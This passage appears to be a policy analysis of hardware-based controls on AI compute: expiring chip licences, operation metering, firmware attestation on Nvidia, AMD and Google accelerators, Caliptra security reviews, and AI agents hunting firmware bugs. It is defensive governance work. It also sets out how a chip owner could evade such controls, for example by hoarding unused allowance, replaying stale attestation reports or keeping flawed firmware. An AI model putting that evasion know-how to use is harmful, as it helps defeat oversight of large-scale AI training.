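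The authority would have to word this rule carefully, because if each accelerator may link to any 64 others, an owner can build a grid of thousands without any chip exceeding its limit. Ansari describes a 2024 proposal from RAND, a US research organisation, that prevents this. Under its "Fixed Set", a group's members are settled in advance and can exchange data quickly only with each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also suggests capping how many accelerators can be interconnected.

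However, slow links to the outside may not be enough. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections.

### Proposals for expiring licences

Several governance proposals rely on licences that expire. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where a rule required one, a current operating licence.

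Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence should state the lowest firmware version it covers. An owner who refused to update would then lose the use of the chip when the current licence ran out. This would retire old releases without the fuses that Caliptra relies on.

RAND's version, Offline Licensing, which Ansari also summarises, cuts the accelerator to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme that unlocks features on a processor the customer already has. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal form that a vendor could deliver as a firmware update. The chip would need secure boot, protection against reverting to old firmware, and secure non-volatile memory.

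*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) adds a usage budget to the expiry date. The chip checks both locally, so it doesn't need to contact the authority while it is working. The budget has to be in a unit that hardware can meter, such as operations or running time, because attestation can't verify a vaguer quantity. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could secretly leave a chip idle and save up the unused allowance, which is one reason to have an expiry date as well.

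All of these are designs, but they build on technology that already works. CNAS lists phones that refuse unauthorised apps and Google's remote checks on its own servers as examples, and says that current AI chips have some of the parts its module needs. RAND found fused keys, secure boot and attestation on the H100. But CNAS warned in January 2024 that companies don't typically build commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering and off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

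### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would add a "guarantee processor" to each accelerator and seal the two together in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could sign claims about how the owner has used the chip, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact figure. It could also enforce a set of rules, which the chip's owner or a group of governments might control.

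In Petrie and Aarne's design for updating the rules, the processor counts valid signatures from different approved signers and accepts the new firmware if there are enough. For instance, seven governments might hold keys, with any five able to approve a change. Caliptra's start-up code has no equivalent, because it requires one vendor and one owner to sign.

Counting operations across a cluster is harder than counting them on one chip. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, counting A's operations twice and giving 5,000. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each processor keeps a separate count for every accelerator that contributed to its data and sends the whole list with any data it passes on. The recipient keeps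 the higher count for each accelerator. In this example, the list would show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million accelerators would be about 30 megabytes.

An owner might try to restart the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. The processor could refuse outside data until an auditor had inspected it, or until it was three months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, the owner would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷.

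Petrie and colleagues suggest building the guarantee processor by extending an existing open-source design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Caliptra already has some of what it needs, including secure boot, protection against old firmware and quantum-resistant signatures, but the remaining requirements are much more demanding. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to read the accelerator's memory and encrypt at least 800 gigabits a second, or control other hardware that does. They also want it to recalculate a random sample of the accelerator's results, for which it should ideally match one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. A block that did all this would have little in common with Caliptra, so it seems more realistic to use Caliptra as it is to start the larger processor and attest to its firmware.

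Very little of this exists so far. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power use from outside. They only sketch the operation-counting method, and they say that automated checks on whole workloads need significant research. Their plan for a working system would cost between $10 million and $100 million, and companies could deploy it in two to four years if it were easy to fit to existing hardware. If chipmakers had to build it into new accelerators, the new ones would take roughly four to eight years to displace the older ones in leading AI work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also says that governance built fully into the chip isn't yet available for most hardware, but that confidential computing can already protect smaller models.

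### Is a firmware rule too coarse?

One objection is that a rule about firmware misses what people worry about. The danger, if there is one, comes from a particular model or what somebody does with it, rather than from the accelerator's firmware. The same approved firmware release will run both harmless and dangerous jobs.

A workload rule needs secure firmware to run on. If an owner can replace the firmware, removing a licence check is no harder than changing 64 to 255. Petrie's licensing design depends on secure boot and rollback protection for this reason. A rule about firmware can protect a meter, a usage limit or a licence check, even though it doesn't regulate the workload.

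I find this reply convincing for rules about quantities. Firmware can plausibly count operations, running time and linked accelerators, and stop the chip when a count gets too high. Those three counts could be very useful to an authority that wanted to license large clusters or make exported chips stop working without renewal.

The argument is much less convincing for rules about the type of work. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. At that accuracy, a classifier in a data centre that ran 1,000 jobs a day would get about 50 wrong every day. The figure also comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against owners who disguise their work. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner who can see the result might keep adjusting a forbidden job until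 it passes.

Two stricter methods are possible. Developers could declare every operation and let the enforcer check a sample, but at a kilobyte per kernel and 10 kernels a second per accelerator, 100,000 accelerators would generate a gigabyte of records every second. Alternatively, the firmware could accept work only from an approved software framework that lacks the functions needed for forbidden jobs. This would be easier to check, but developers would have to rewrite their programs to fit the framework and would probably resent it.

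None of these methods can check compliance with rules about purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The chip does the same calculations whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

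## Finding out what a given accelerator supports

A rule about firmware or workloads can use only features accelerators have. A company's support for a standards project doesn't show what it has built into its chips, so an authority has to check each product.

Google has given good evidence that OpenTitan, the other open-source root of trust, is deployed. Its *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) names the chip's manufacturer, Nuvoton, and a product anyone can buy, the Chromebook laptop. Companies have been vaguer about Caliptra. In *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) reported "broad adoption" in secure devices but didn't name one. Google (2024) wrote that Caliptra builds trust in the firmware on chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs", without naming a model.

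### Six checks

1. Does the chip contain Caliptra or the vendor's own root of trust? A product security document that names the block and its version would settle this. The authority could also ask the committee that licenses the Caliptra trademark, which, according to CHIPS Alliance, consists of the four founding companies. The chip's certificates offer a clue, because Caliptra issues separate ones for the owner's identity, the boot code and the runtime code. But another root of trust could arrange its certificates in the same way.

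2. If it is Caliptra, which mode does it use? Version 1.x has only passive mode. For version 2.x, the authority needs the chipmaker's integration documents. It could try loading an unlisted firmware file on a spare chip, but if the file failed to start, the chipmaker's own secure boot might have blocked it.

3. Which SPDM version does the device support? The command GET_VERSION returns the answer.

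4. Does the device sign its measurements? The reply to GET_CAPABILITIES includes a field called MEAS_CAP, which is 0 for no measurements, 1 for unsigned measurements and 2 for signed ones. The authority should then request a signed report with a fresh random number and check the signature.

5. Are reference values public? The authority looks for the vendor's values for the exact firmware release on the device and compares them with the report.

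6. Can the owner install a key? The question covers both a certificate for the device's identity and a key for signing firmware. For certificates, the authority can try the SPDM installation command. For firmware, it needs the secure boot documentation, or a spare device on which to install an owner's key and confirm that firmware without the owner's signature fails to start.

Certificate installation is still changing. OCP's scheme for provisioning identities currently uses vendor-defined SPDM messages, and its designers expect SPDM 1.5 to include the feature (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). An authority should ask about this scheme by name, because a device can support a recent SPDM version without supporting this scheme.

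A mismatch at step 5 can occur without tampering. Nvidia's diagnostics can permanently turn off a faulty memory channel on a Hopper GPU, which changes the measurements. Nvidia warns that drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise this repair, so attestation may fail on a repaired GPU.

### Querying a device

Several of these checks take only a few commands. Nvidia documents them for the switch tray of its GB200 system, which connects the GPUs in a rack. An inspector would work through the tray's management processor:

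1. Log in over the network and request a list of the parts that can attest. The tray lists five: the management processor, a CPU, a programmable chip and two switch chips.
2. Choose a part and download its certificate chain.
3. Send a random number and request all the measurements.
4. Wait for the management processor to collect them, then download the signed result. It includes the SPDM version, which is 1.1.0 in Nvidia's example.

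The inspector should always supply the random number. It is optional in Nvidia's command-line tool, and the management processor generates one if the user doesn't provide it. An operator who controlled that processor might then return a report from before a firmware change. The operator also controls the login, so the inspector would need an account or a legal right to one.

These commands check the switch tray but not the firmware on the GPUs. Unlike Caliptra, the security chips that respond are separate from the parts they measure.

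### Nvidia's network devices

Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the NVLink6 switch chip, the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network adapters, and the BlueField-3 data-processing unit. They all use SPDM 1.1, which is below OCP's minimum version. Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* calls BlueField's internal root of trust the Platform Security Controller, so step 1 points to a proprietary design for BlueField.

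Nvidia (2025) lists eight SPDM commands that let a verifier learn the device's capabilities, agree on algorithms, read its certificates, challenge it to prove its identity and collect measurements. The MEAS_CAP capability field is 2, which means the measurements are signed. None of the eight commands installs a new certificate, so an authority couldn't use them to add its own.

Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the three ConnectX adapters and BlueField-3 as having public reference values, but not the NVLink6 switch chip. Nvidia describes five entries for ConnectX-7: a version number for the measurement format and a hash for each of four levels of boot firmware.

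Those entries would cover only the first of the four conditions in the earlier example, that the firmware's hash is on an approved list. They don't include a security version number, debug status or owner's key. To check those, an authority would have to find out whether the adapter reports them and then set the expected values itself.

An IETF working group found further problems when it examined one ConnectX-7 file in April 2025. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* notes that the reference entry names the vendor but not the type of product, so software can't sort the entries by product. The file links to the certificate that verifies its signature, but the working group would have preferred the file to include the certificates themselves. The group also had to remove two outer labels before its software could read the file, because a later draft of CoRIM had dropped them. These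 faults are small, but an authority collecting files from many vendors would need software to handle each one.

The command list and reference tables leave out who may sign the firmware and whether an owner can require a second signature. For these devices, steps 3 to 5 are easy to complete from public documents, but the firmware half of step 6 isn't.

### AMD's MA35D

The MA35D is an AMD card for processing video. *SPDM Attestation*, a 2023 document from Xilinx, which AMD bought, describes ten firmware images that the card can measure: an active copy and a backup of each of five pieces of firmware. A small controller on the card answers SPDM requests, and AMD's tools put the expected measurements in a signed CoRIM file.

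The card can neither sign its measurements nor prove its identity. Its MEAS_CAP is 1, and Xilinx states that "Signature and Challenge are not supported". The reference values include firmware version numbers as well as hashes, so in that respect the documentation looks at least as good as the ConnectX-7 documentation.

Suppose somebody edits one of the ten images. The card measures the edited file and sends the new hash to the server's management processor. An operator who controls that processor can replace that hash with the approved one from the CoRIM file. The signature on the CoRIM file shows only that the expected values are AMD's, so a verifier can't use it to confirm that the reply came from the card.

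The controller specifies SHA-384 as its measurement algorithm but calculates the measurements with SHA3-384. The two functions produce hashes of the same length but with different values, so a verifier that hashed the genuine firmware with SHA-384 would report a mismatch.

Xilinx doesn't state the SPDM version, though an inspector could get it from the card with one command. The document explains how to generate a CoRIM file but doesn't say where to download one. It also doesn't make clear whether the card has a protected private key that later firmware could use for signing.

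The MA35D and Nvidia's network devices show that "supports SPDM" on a data sheet isn't enough information, because the phrase is true both of a device that signs its evidence and of one that can't. An authority can't infer from these products what the companies' AI accelerators do.

### Current AI accelerators

Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 is the best-documented AI accelerator, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from reverse engineering. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces together its design from patents, presentations and experiments with the one open-source component, the driver module that runs in the operating system's kernel. A small processor on the GPU checks Nvidia's signature on the main management firmware before starting it. The GPU also produces a signed report with 64 measurement records, which a verifier compares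 with Nvidia's published values.

Even after this work, Gu and colleagues couldn't tell which security processor is responsible for the attestation report. Nvidia's patents name one, while a 2023 presentation names another. They point out that this makes no difference to a user, because both processors are in the trusted part of the GPU. But it would matter to an authority deciding which firmware to inspect.

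Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* explains how to download signed reference values for Hopper and its successor, Blackwell. They cover the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The files use an XML format instead of CoRIM, so an authority would need to read both formats to check Nvidia's GPUs and network adapters. The meaning of the values can also be hard to establish, as a question on Nvidia's developer forum suggests: *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

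Nvidia has announced confidential computing across the whole rack for its newer Vera Rubin system, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA launches Vera Rubin architecture at CES 2026*. That implies some way to verify the GPUs, but it doesn't identify the root of trust.

AMD's brochure for the MI350 series advertises secure boot and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation". Caliptra uses DICE, but so do other designs, so AMD's wording doesn't show that the chips contain Caliptra. Peddie reports in *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* that the newer MI455X has a silicon root of trust and supports SPDM, but doesn't give the SPDM version or name the root of trust's design.

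Google's Ironwood TPU has an integrated root of trust with hardware support for secure boot and secure debugging. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) also lists support for Component Measurement and Authentication, which carries SPDM messages over the link between the chip and its server. The paper doesn't name Caliptra. Google's general position on TPUs makes Caliptra a plausible candidate for the root of trust, but that is a guess.

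Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, says that Microsoft put its Integrated HSM, a chip that protects cryptographic keys, in all new Azure servers in 2025. Kelly describes Caliptra as another part of the same architecture but doesn't connect it to a particular processor or accelerator. The HSM's deployment is therefore not evidence that Microsoft's Maia 200 accelerator contains Caliptra.

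In the table, "documented" means a technical or product document describes the feature, and "announced" means only launch coverage mentions it. "Unknown" means the sources discussed here don't show whether the feature exists.

| Accelerator | Root of trust | SPDM | Signed measurements | Public reference values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | Documented, Nvidia's own | Documented, version unknown | Documented | Documented |
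| Nvidia Blackwell | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Documented |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AMD MI350 series | Documented DICE identity, design unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AMD MI455X | Announced, design unknown | Announced, version unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google Ironwood | Documented, design unknown | Hardware support documented, version unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
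| Google TPU 8t and 8i | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The table omits Caliptra's mode because none of these sources names an AI accelerator that contains Caliptra. It also omits support for an owner's key, which is unknown in every row. An authority that wanted to share control of firmware through the owner's key should therefore ask the vendors early whether they support one.

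### Chips from other companies

Caliptra has attracted companies beyond its founders. CHIPS Alliance lists ASPEED, Axiado, Marvell, Nuvoton and ScaleFlux among its participants, and speakers from Intel, Samsung and NXP were on the programme for Caliptra sessions at OCP's October 2026 summit. Intel's appearance is a change from April 2024, when it was outside the group and promoting its own on-chip security technology.

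At least one participant, Axiado, offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its Trusted Control/Compute Unit, a chip that helps secure and manage a server but isn't an AI accelerator. Because Caliptra is optional, a buyer would need to check whether a particular model includes it.

For Chinese accelerators, an authority would have to start at step 1. The project's list of participants includes no Chinese designer of AI accelerators, but this is only weak evidence that Chinese designers don't use its code, since anyone can use it without joining. A treaty that covered both American and Chinese chips would need equivalent documents from both sides, or spare chips for inspectors to test.

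### How long new hardware would take

Caliptra's history gives some idea of how long a new hardware feature, such as a third key slot for an authority, would take to reach the market after governments and chipmakers agreed on it. Caliptra's founders released the 0.5 specification in October 2022. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, reported at the time that Google and Microsoft were aiming to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024. But the final 1.0 specification took about 18 months. When it came out, *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* (Shah, 2024) reported that the first chips would reach the market in 2026, about three and a half years after the 0.5 draft.

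The new accelerators would then have to replace the old ones. If each accelerator stays in service for five years and sales are steady, owners replace a fifth of the fleet each year. If every new accelerator has the feature from a given date, half the fleet will have it two and a half years later, and 90% will have it after four and a half years.

Growing sales would speed this up. If sales double every year, purchases over five years are in the ratio 1:2:4:8:16. The latest year then accounts for just over half of the total (16/31), and the latest three years for 90% (28/31).

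| | Steady sales | Sales doubling each year |
|---|---|---|
| From draft specification to first chips | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Until half the fleet has the feature | 6 years | About 4.5 years |
| Until 90% has it | 8 years | About 6.5 years |

These totals are close to Petrie and Aarne's estimate that new hardware would take four to eight years to displace the old in leading AI work. The five-year service life is an assumption, and a longer service life would delay the result most when sales are steady.

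Product cycles could add some time. Google presented Ironwood in August 2025 and has since introduced its eighth-generation TPUs. If generations are about a year apart, a chipmaker that has just finished a design might need another year to include the feature. Vendors may also keep selling older models.

I think these figures are optimistic for a governance feature. Caliptra's founders wanted it, but some chipmakers might resist adding a third key slot. Owners who disliked the rule could also keep their old accelerators longer, since these would be more valuable to them if the rule applied only to new chips.

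### What a firmware update could add

An authority can get some features without waiting for new hardware. Nvidia added SPDM attestation to ConnectX-7 adapters already on sale through firmware release 28.33.4030. However, Nvidia says the feature works only on secure adapters with production certificates. The update could supply the code for signing reports, but the adapter needed a trustworthy identity from the factory.

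The same limit would apply to accelerators. If a chip already has secure boot and a protected private key, an update could add SPDM commands, measure more settings, or count operations and stop at a set number. It might also add a newer SPDM version, if the chip's SPDM code is replaceable and it has enough memory. Publishing better reference values wouldn't require changing the chip.

An update can't rewrite permanent start-up code or add Caliptra's circuits, new fuses or a wire that keeps a processor from running until its firmware passes a check. It could generate a private key on a chip that had none, but if the key sat in ordinary storage, the owner might copy it and use it to impersonate the chip from another computer.

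The owner also has to install the update and keep it. To stop the owner from reverting to the earlier release, an authority would need the vendor to raise the chip's minimum firmware version, which is possible only on chips that already have rollback protection.

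## Testing whether the root of trust can be relied on

An accelerator can have secure boot, signed measurements and public reference values, and still have a mistake in the code behind any of them. Neither product documents nor an inspector's SPDM commands will show the mistake, so somebody has to read the code or attack the chip to find it. A policy authority would want to know who did that work, what they looked for and what they didn't check.

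### How OCP reviews firmware

Under OCP's S.A.F.E. programme, a vendor picks its reviewer from a list of approved security companies. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets the conditions for joining the list. A committee gives most weight to an applicant's sample reports, which should describe the flaws found and justify any claim that a flaw is absent. A new reviewer gets a one-year trial, and later approvals last one to three years. A reviewer can't be controlled by a company it reviews or have ties to a business that sells vulnerabilities.

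These rules exclude the worst conflicts of interest but leave an ordinary one, because the vendor chooses the reviewer and can switch to another next time. Some reviewers also helped design the programme they now sell. NCC Group, a security consultancy, worked on its testing methods, and IOActive (2026) describes itself as a co-creator of those methods.

Each review starts from a threat model, a description of who might attack the device, how they might do it and what they would be after. The vendor and the reviewer then agree on a scope:

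- Scope 1 covers the architecture and source code, including secure boot, the handling of keys, passwords left in the code and forgotten debug features.
- Scope 2 adds the boundaries between parts of the device that shouldn't fully trust each other.
- Scope 3 adds physical attacks. One example is fault injection, which means disturbing a chip at the right moment so that it skips an instruction or misreads a value.

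Different parts of one chip can have different review scopes. OCP gives the example of a processor whose root of trust gets a scope 3 review while its main cores get a scope 2 review.

The reviewer writes a detailed report for the vendor, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and a short signed report that software can read. The short report identifies the firmware by its hash and lists each vulnerability with a severity score and a brief summary. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, stress that nothing is published unless the vendor asks for it. The vendor can also delay publication of a finding or the whole report, typically for up to 90 days, while it prepares a fix. But it must publish the short report to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement for that firmware.

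A S.A.F.E. reviewer confirms that a competent examination took place and records what it found, but does not pass or fail the device. Each buyer decides whether the findings matter. A flaw that lets an attacker crash a device might be tolerable in one data centre and unacceptable in another. The programme's labels obscure this. Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* page calls a reviewed device an "approved product", and the firmware company AMI called its own review a "certification award".

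### NCC Group's review of Caliptra

NCC Group examined Caliptra's firmware for Microsoft in August and September 2023. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of 30 person-days of work by two consultants. The consultants reviewed the permanent start-up code, the boot code and the runtime firmware. The circuit design was out of scope, but they consulted it when necessary.

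| Severity | Findings | Examples, by class |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | None |
| High | 2 | A race between checking firmware and loading it; interference between separate users of the attestation service |
| Medium | 5 | Information leaking through timing; weak protection against fault injection |
| Low | 6 | Memory not reliably cleared; a small memory overflow |
| Informational | 13 | Outdated software libraries; code that didn't match its comments |

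Both high-severity findings would have mattered to a firmware rule. The first flaw could have let a chip approve a clean firmware file and then run a malicious one. The second could have changed the measurements and keys that another component's attestation relies on.

The developers had dealt with all 26 findings by 13 October 2023. According to the summary, they fixed every one, but the table of findings lists one informational item as a risk they accepted. The consultants praised the choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and found only one minor memory corruption problem.

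The review had gaps. Caliptra's code has hundreds of blocks in which the programmers turned off some of Rust's safety checks. The consultants didn't have time to read them all, so they concentrated on those an outsider could reach. For one part of the design, they had to use an old specification because the current draft was private.

The review's age is now a bigger limitation, because it predates Caliptra 1.0 and therefore the subsystem that authorises the rest of a chip's firmware. An authority interested in Caliptra 2.x would need a newer review. In March 2026, IOActive described its own assessment of Caliptra as ongoing.

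Kisliakov and colleagues also noticed that when another part of the chip loads Caliptra's firmware, the chain of measurements begins with that part rather than with Caliptra. An authority would therefore need a review of the chipmaker's loading code as well as Caliptra itself.

### Reviews as a condition of approval

OCP's S.O.L.I.D. rules are the nearest precedent for making a review compulsory. Hummel (2026) says in *Requirements* that every product must have a S.A.F.E. review and a published short report. The product may still have vulnerabilities, and buyers decide case by case whether to accept them. According to Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* page, vendors declare their own compliance with S.O.L.I.D. and reviewers check the declarations. Semiconductor Engineering explains that if a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is still secure.

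An authority could adopt a similar condition and approve a firmware hash only if a short report exists for the same hash. Software could make the comparison automatically. Bryankel announced an Intel demonstration for October 2023 that linked S.A.F.E. reports to attestation in this way. But the authority would have to change the terms of the review:

1. It should choose the reviewer, or at least be able to reject the vendor's choice.
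2. The threat model should name the owner as an attacker, and the root of trust should get a scope 3 review.
3. The authority should see the detailed report and any delayed findings. Otherwise it might approve a release that has a serious flaw known only to the vendor and the reviewer.
4. It should judge the seriousness of each flaw for itself.

A flaw that Caliptra's developers disclosed in August 2026 illustrates the fourth point. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a way to bypass secure boot in subsystem mode. The chip could run altered firmware while its attestation kept reporting the hash of the approved file. The developers scored the flaw at 5.6 out of 10, or "medium", and an attacker would first need control of other firmware on the chip. But few failures could be worse for a firmware rule, because the verifier would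 see nothing wrong. An authority that rejected only firmware with "high" or "critical" flaws would have accepted firmware with this one.

The work each review takes would also limit how often a vendor could release firmware. OCP expects a review of every production version. If each took 30 person-days, monthly releases of one product would need 360 person-days of review a year. Kondziela and colleagues say that follow-up reviews concentrate on what has changed, which should reduce the work. An authority would still need a faster procedure for urgent security fixes, perhaps a provisional approval that lapses if the full review isn't completed.

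Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* says that a manufacturer must complete a separate trademark audit before it can claim to use Caliptra, and that many companies combine this audit with a S.A.F.E. review. The audit would give an authority useful evidence about how a chipmaker had built Caliptra into a particular chip, but it wouldn't replace an inspection of the factory where the chip gets its keys.

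### AI agents searching for bugs

A team of reviewers can read only a limited amount of code in 30 days. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *MJOLNIR*, used AI agents to review root-of-trust code. This code is hard to check with automated tools because many of its bugs don't cause a crash. For example, the firmware may accept a command from an unauthorized caller. The code also does some odd things deliberately, such as checking the same value twice to guard against fault injection, which a tool might report as mistakes.

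Mjolnir therefore gives its agents a description of each project's security goals. The search then has six steps:

1. One agent surveys the project and summarises which parts trust each other and which oddities are deliberate.
2. Other agents read one file each and report possible bugs.
3. Another agent merges reports that have the same cause.
4. A sceptical agent rejects reports that the code doesn't support.
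5. For each remaining report, an agent writes a test that tries to trigger the bug in the project's own test tools, without changing the code under test.
6. The sceptical agent examines the test and its result.

MacDonald and colleagues ran the system on parts of Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, about 72,000 lines in all. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs.

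| Code searched | Runs | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | 9, with three AI models | 37 |
| Caliptra MCU start-up code and protocols | 1 | 9 |
| Caliptra's key-derivation component | 1 | 0 |
| OpenTitan's first replaceable boot stage | 1 | 3 |
| OpenTitan circuit design | 1 | 5 |
| OpenPRoT services | 1 | 10 |

Counting new bugs doesn't show how many the agents missed. To estimate that, MacDonald and colleagues took a Caliptra firmware release from March 2026 and listed 34 security-relevant bugs that the developers fixed later. Five had CVEs, entries in the standard public list of vulnerabilities. Both AI models in this test had training cutoffs in March, before the fixes, so they shouldn't have learned the answers in training.

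Mjolnir's best run, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, found 17 of the 34 issues, including all five CVEs and 12 of the 22 other bugs that an attacker might use, but none of the seven missing precautions. The best single agent with the same model found 12. With another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Mjolnir found 10 and the best single agent found 7. Ten of the bugs that both Mjolnir runs missed mostly involved outside specifications or hardware behaviour across restarts, which are hard to see by reading one file at a time.

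### How far to trust the count

The total of 64 includes repeats because nobody removed duplicates across the nine runs on Caliptra's runtime firmware. A bug found in three runs could count three times. For one model, MacDonald and colleagues matched findings by their place in the code, which reduced 24 confirmed findings to about 16 separate issues. On that basis, the total number of separate issues is probably closer to 50 than to 64.

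When more than one Caliptra maintainer judged the same finding, they agreed on whether it was real only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance by the study's own statistical measure. One maintainer tended to ask whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself, while another was more willing to count a missing precaution. MacDonald and colleagues settled the 26 disputes themselves and accepted 20 of the findings as real. Leaving out every disputed finding would have kept the agents' success rate with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 100%, but on 18 findings instead of 24.

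"Security-relevant" is also a broad term here. It includes missing precautions that matter only if an attacker already has some other foothold, and a finding could count without being demonstrated on a real chip. An authority that wanted to ban firmware with known security bugs would need a narrower definition of a bug than these experts used.

Four of the five authors did the work while at Google, which co-founded Caliptra, and Lundin is listed under the Caliptra project. Their knowledge of the code probably made the agents more effective, but they had an interest in showing that their tool worked. The maintainers who judged the findings didn't know which system had produced them, which limits the bias. An early Mjolnir prototype had discovered one of the five CVEs, so that part of the test wasn't entirely new.

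Even with a lower total, a few runs of an automated tool found dozens of previously unknown flaws in code that specialists had written and others had reviewed. An authority should assume that any root of trust it approves still has undiscovered flaws.

### Flaws that updates can't remove

How much a flaw matters depends partly on where it is. In June 2026 Caliptra's developers disclosed a flaw in the runtime firmware that let an attacker bypass the check on the MCU's firmware during a live update. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) lists two corrected releases, 2.0.2 and 2.1.1. An ordinary owner would want to install one, but an owner hoping to evade a firmware rule would prefer the flawed release, so the authority would also need the chip's minimum version number raised.

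The August flaw, which left attestation reporting the approved hash, is in versions 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 of the start-up code. Like one of NCC Group's high-severity findings from 2023, it is a race between checking firmware and loading it. No update can rewrite start-up code, so the flaw is permanent in any chip that already has it. Mistakes in the circuit design, such as the five that the agents found in OpenTitan's, are also permanent.

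A correction to permanent code therefore reaches only new chips. By the earlier estimate for steady sales, half the accelerators in use would still have the flaw two and a half years after corrected ones went on sale. Few chips may contain the flawed 2.1 code, because the first chips with even version 1.0 were due only in 2026.

Replaceable firmware can sometimes keep attackers from reaching a permanent flaw. To exploit the August flaw, an attacker needs control of the MCU's firmware, so a vendor can reduce the danger by keeping that firmware free of other bugs. An authority could also record the version of each chip's start-up code in its register of chips. If someone later found a flaw in one version, the authority would know which chips to inspect more often or stop licensing.

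### Does publishing the code help attackers?

NCC Group and MacDonald and colleagues could examine Caliptra so thoroughly partly because its code is public, which lets anyone else do the same. A Mjolnir run with Gemini 4 Argon on Caliptra's runtime firmware cost about $31 on average, which an accelerator owner looking for a way around a rule could easily afford.

Publication is riskiest for permanent code such as the start-up code, because a public fix shows attackers what is wrong with every chip already made. MacDonald and colleagues withheld the details of their new findings while the projects worked on fixes, but acknowledge that some flaws may remain in deployed devices.

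Secrecy doesn't remove flaws either, and it makes them harder for outsiders to find and report. With a closed design such as Nvidia's H100, an authority might have to take the vendor's word. Secrecy may also be becoming less useful to defenders. MacDonald and colleagues cite several AI systems that search compiled firmware for flaws without its source code.

On balance, openness helps defenders more before a chip goes to the factory and attackers more afterwards, which is a reason to publish early and search hard for flaws before manufacture. Three root-of-trust projects already run Mjolnir on proposed code changes, and it checked more than 800 of them in four months. One search isn't enough, because in five identical runs on Caliptra's runtime firmware, 16 of the 25 issues turned up in only one run. An authority could require several searches with different AI models before a chipmaker finalises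 its start-up code, and could afford to run some itself.

### When the owner is the attacker

Even if testers found every bug, a firmware rule would still depend on protecting the physical chip from the company that owns it. The CHIPS Alliance threat model for Caliptra is demanding in some respects. For the most valuable secrets, it assumes the attacker already controls all the replaceable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own. It covers attackers who inject faults through the chip's pins, change its temperature, or infer secrets from its power use, radio emissions or sound.

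Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package. For attacks that are in scope, CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends defences against fault injection and power analysis but does not require them, and it leaves physical design to each chipmaker. Two accelerators with identical Caliptra code could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist an attack.

OCP's rules for whole servers are less demanding. Hummel requires that an attack through the parts of a server people can reach in normal operation need special equipment and considerable time. On a server in a rack, that means the front panel, so the requirement doesn't cover an owner who takes the server out of the rack and unscrews the lid.

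| | Attacker in Caliptra's threat model | Owner evading a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Full access to the outside of the chip | The same, plus the inside and any number of spare chips |
| Time | Not stated | Years |
| Opening the package | Out of scope | Possible, at the cost of some chips |
| Control of power, cooling and network | Power and temperature at the chip | All of them, permanently |
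| Wish to install security fixes | Not considered | Only if the fixes don't close a useful loophole |

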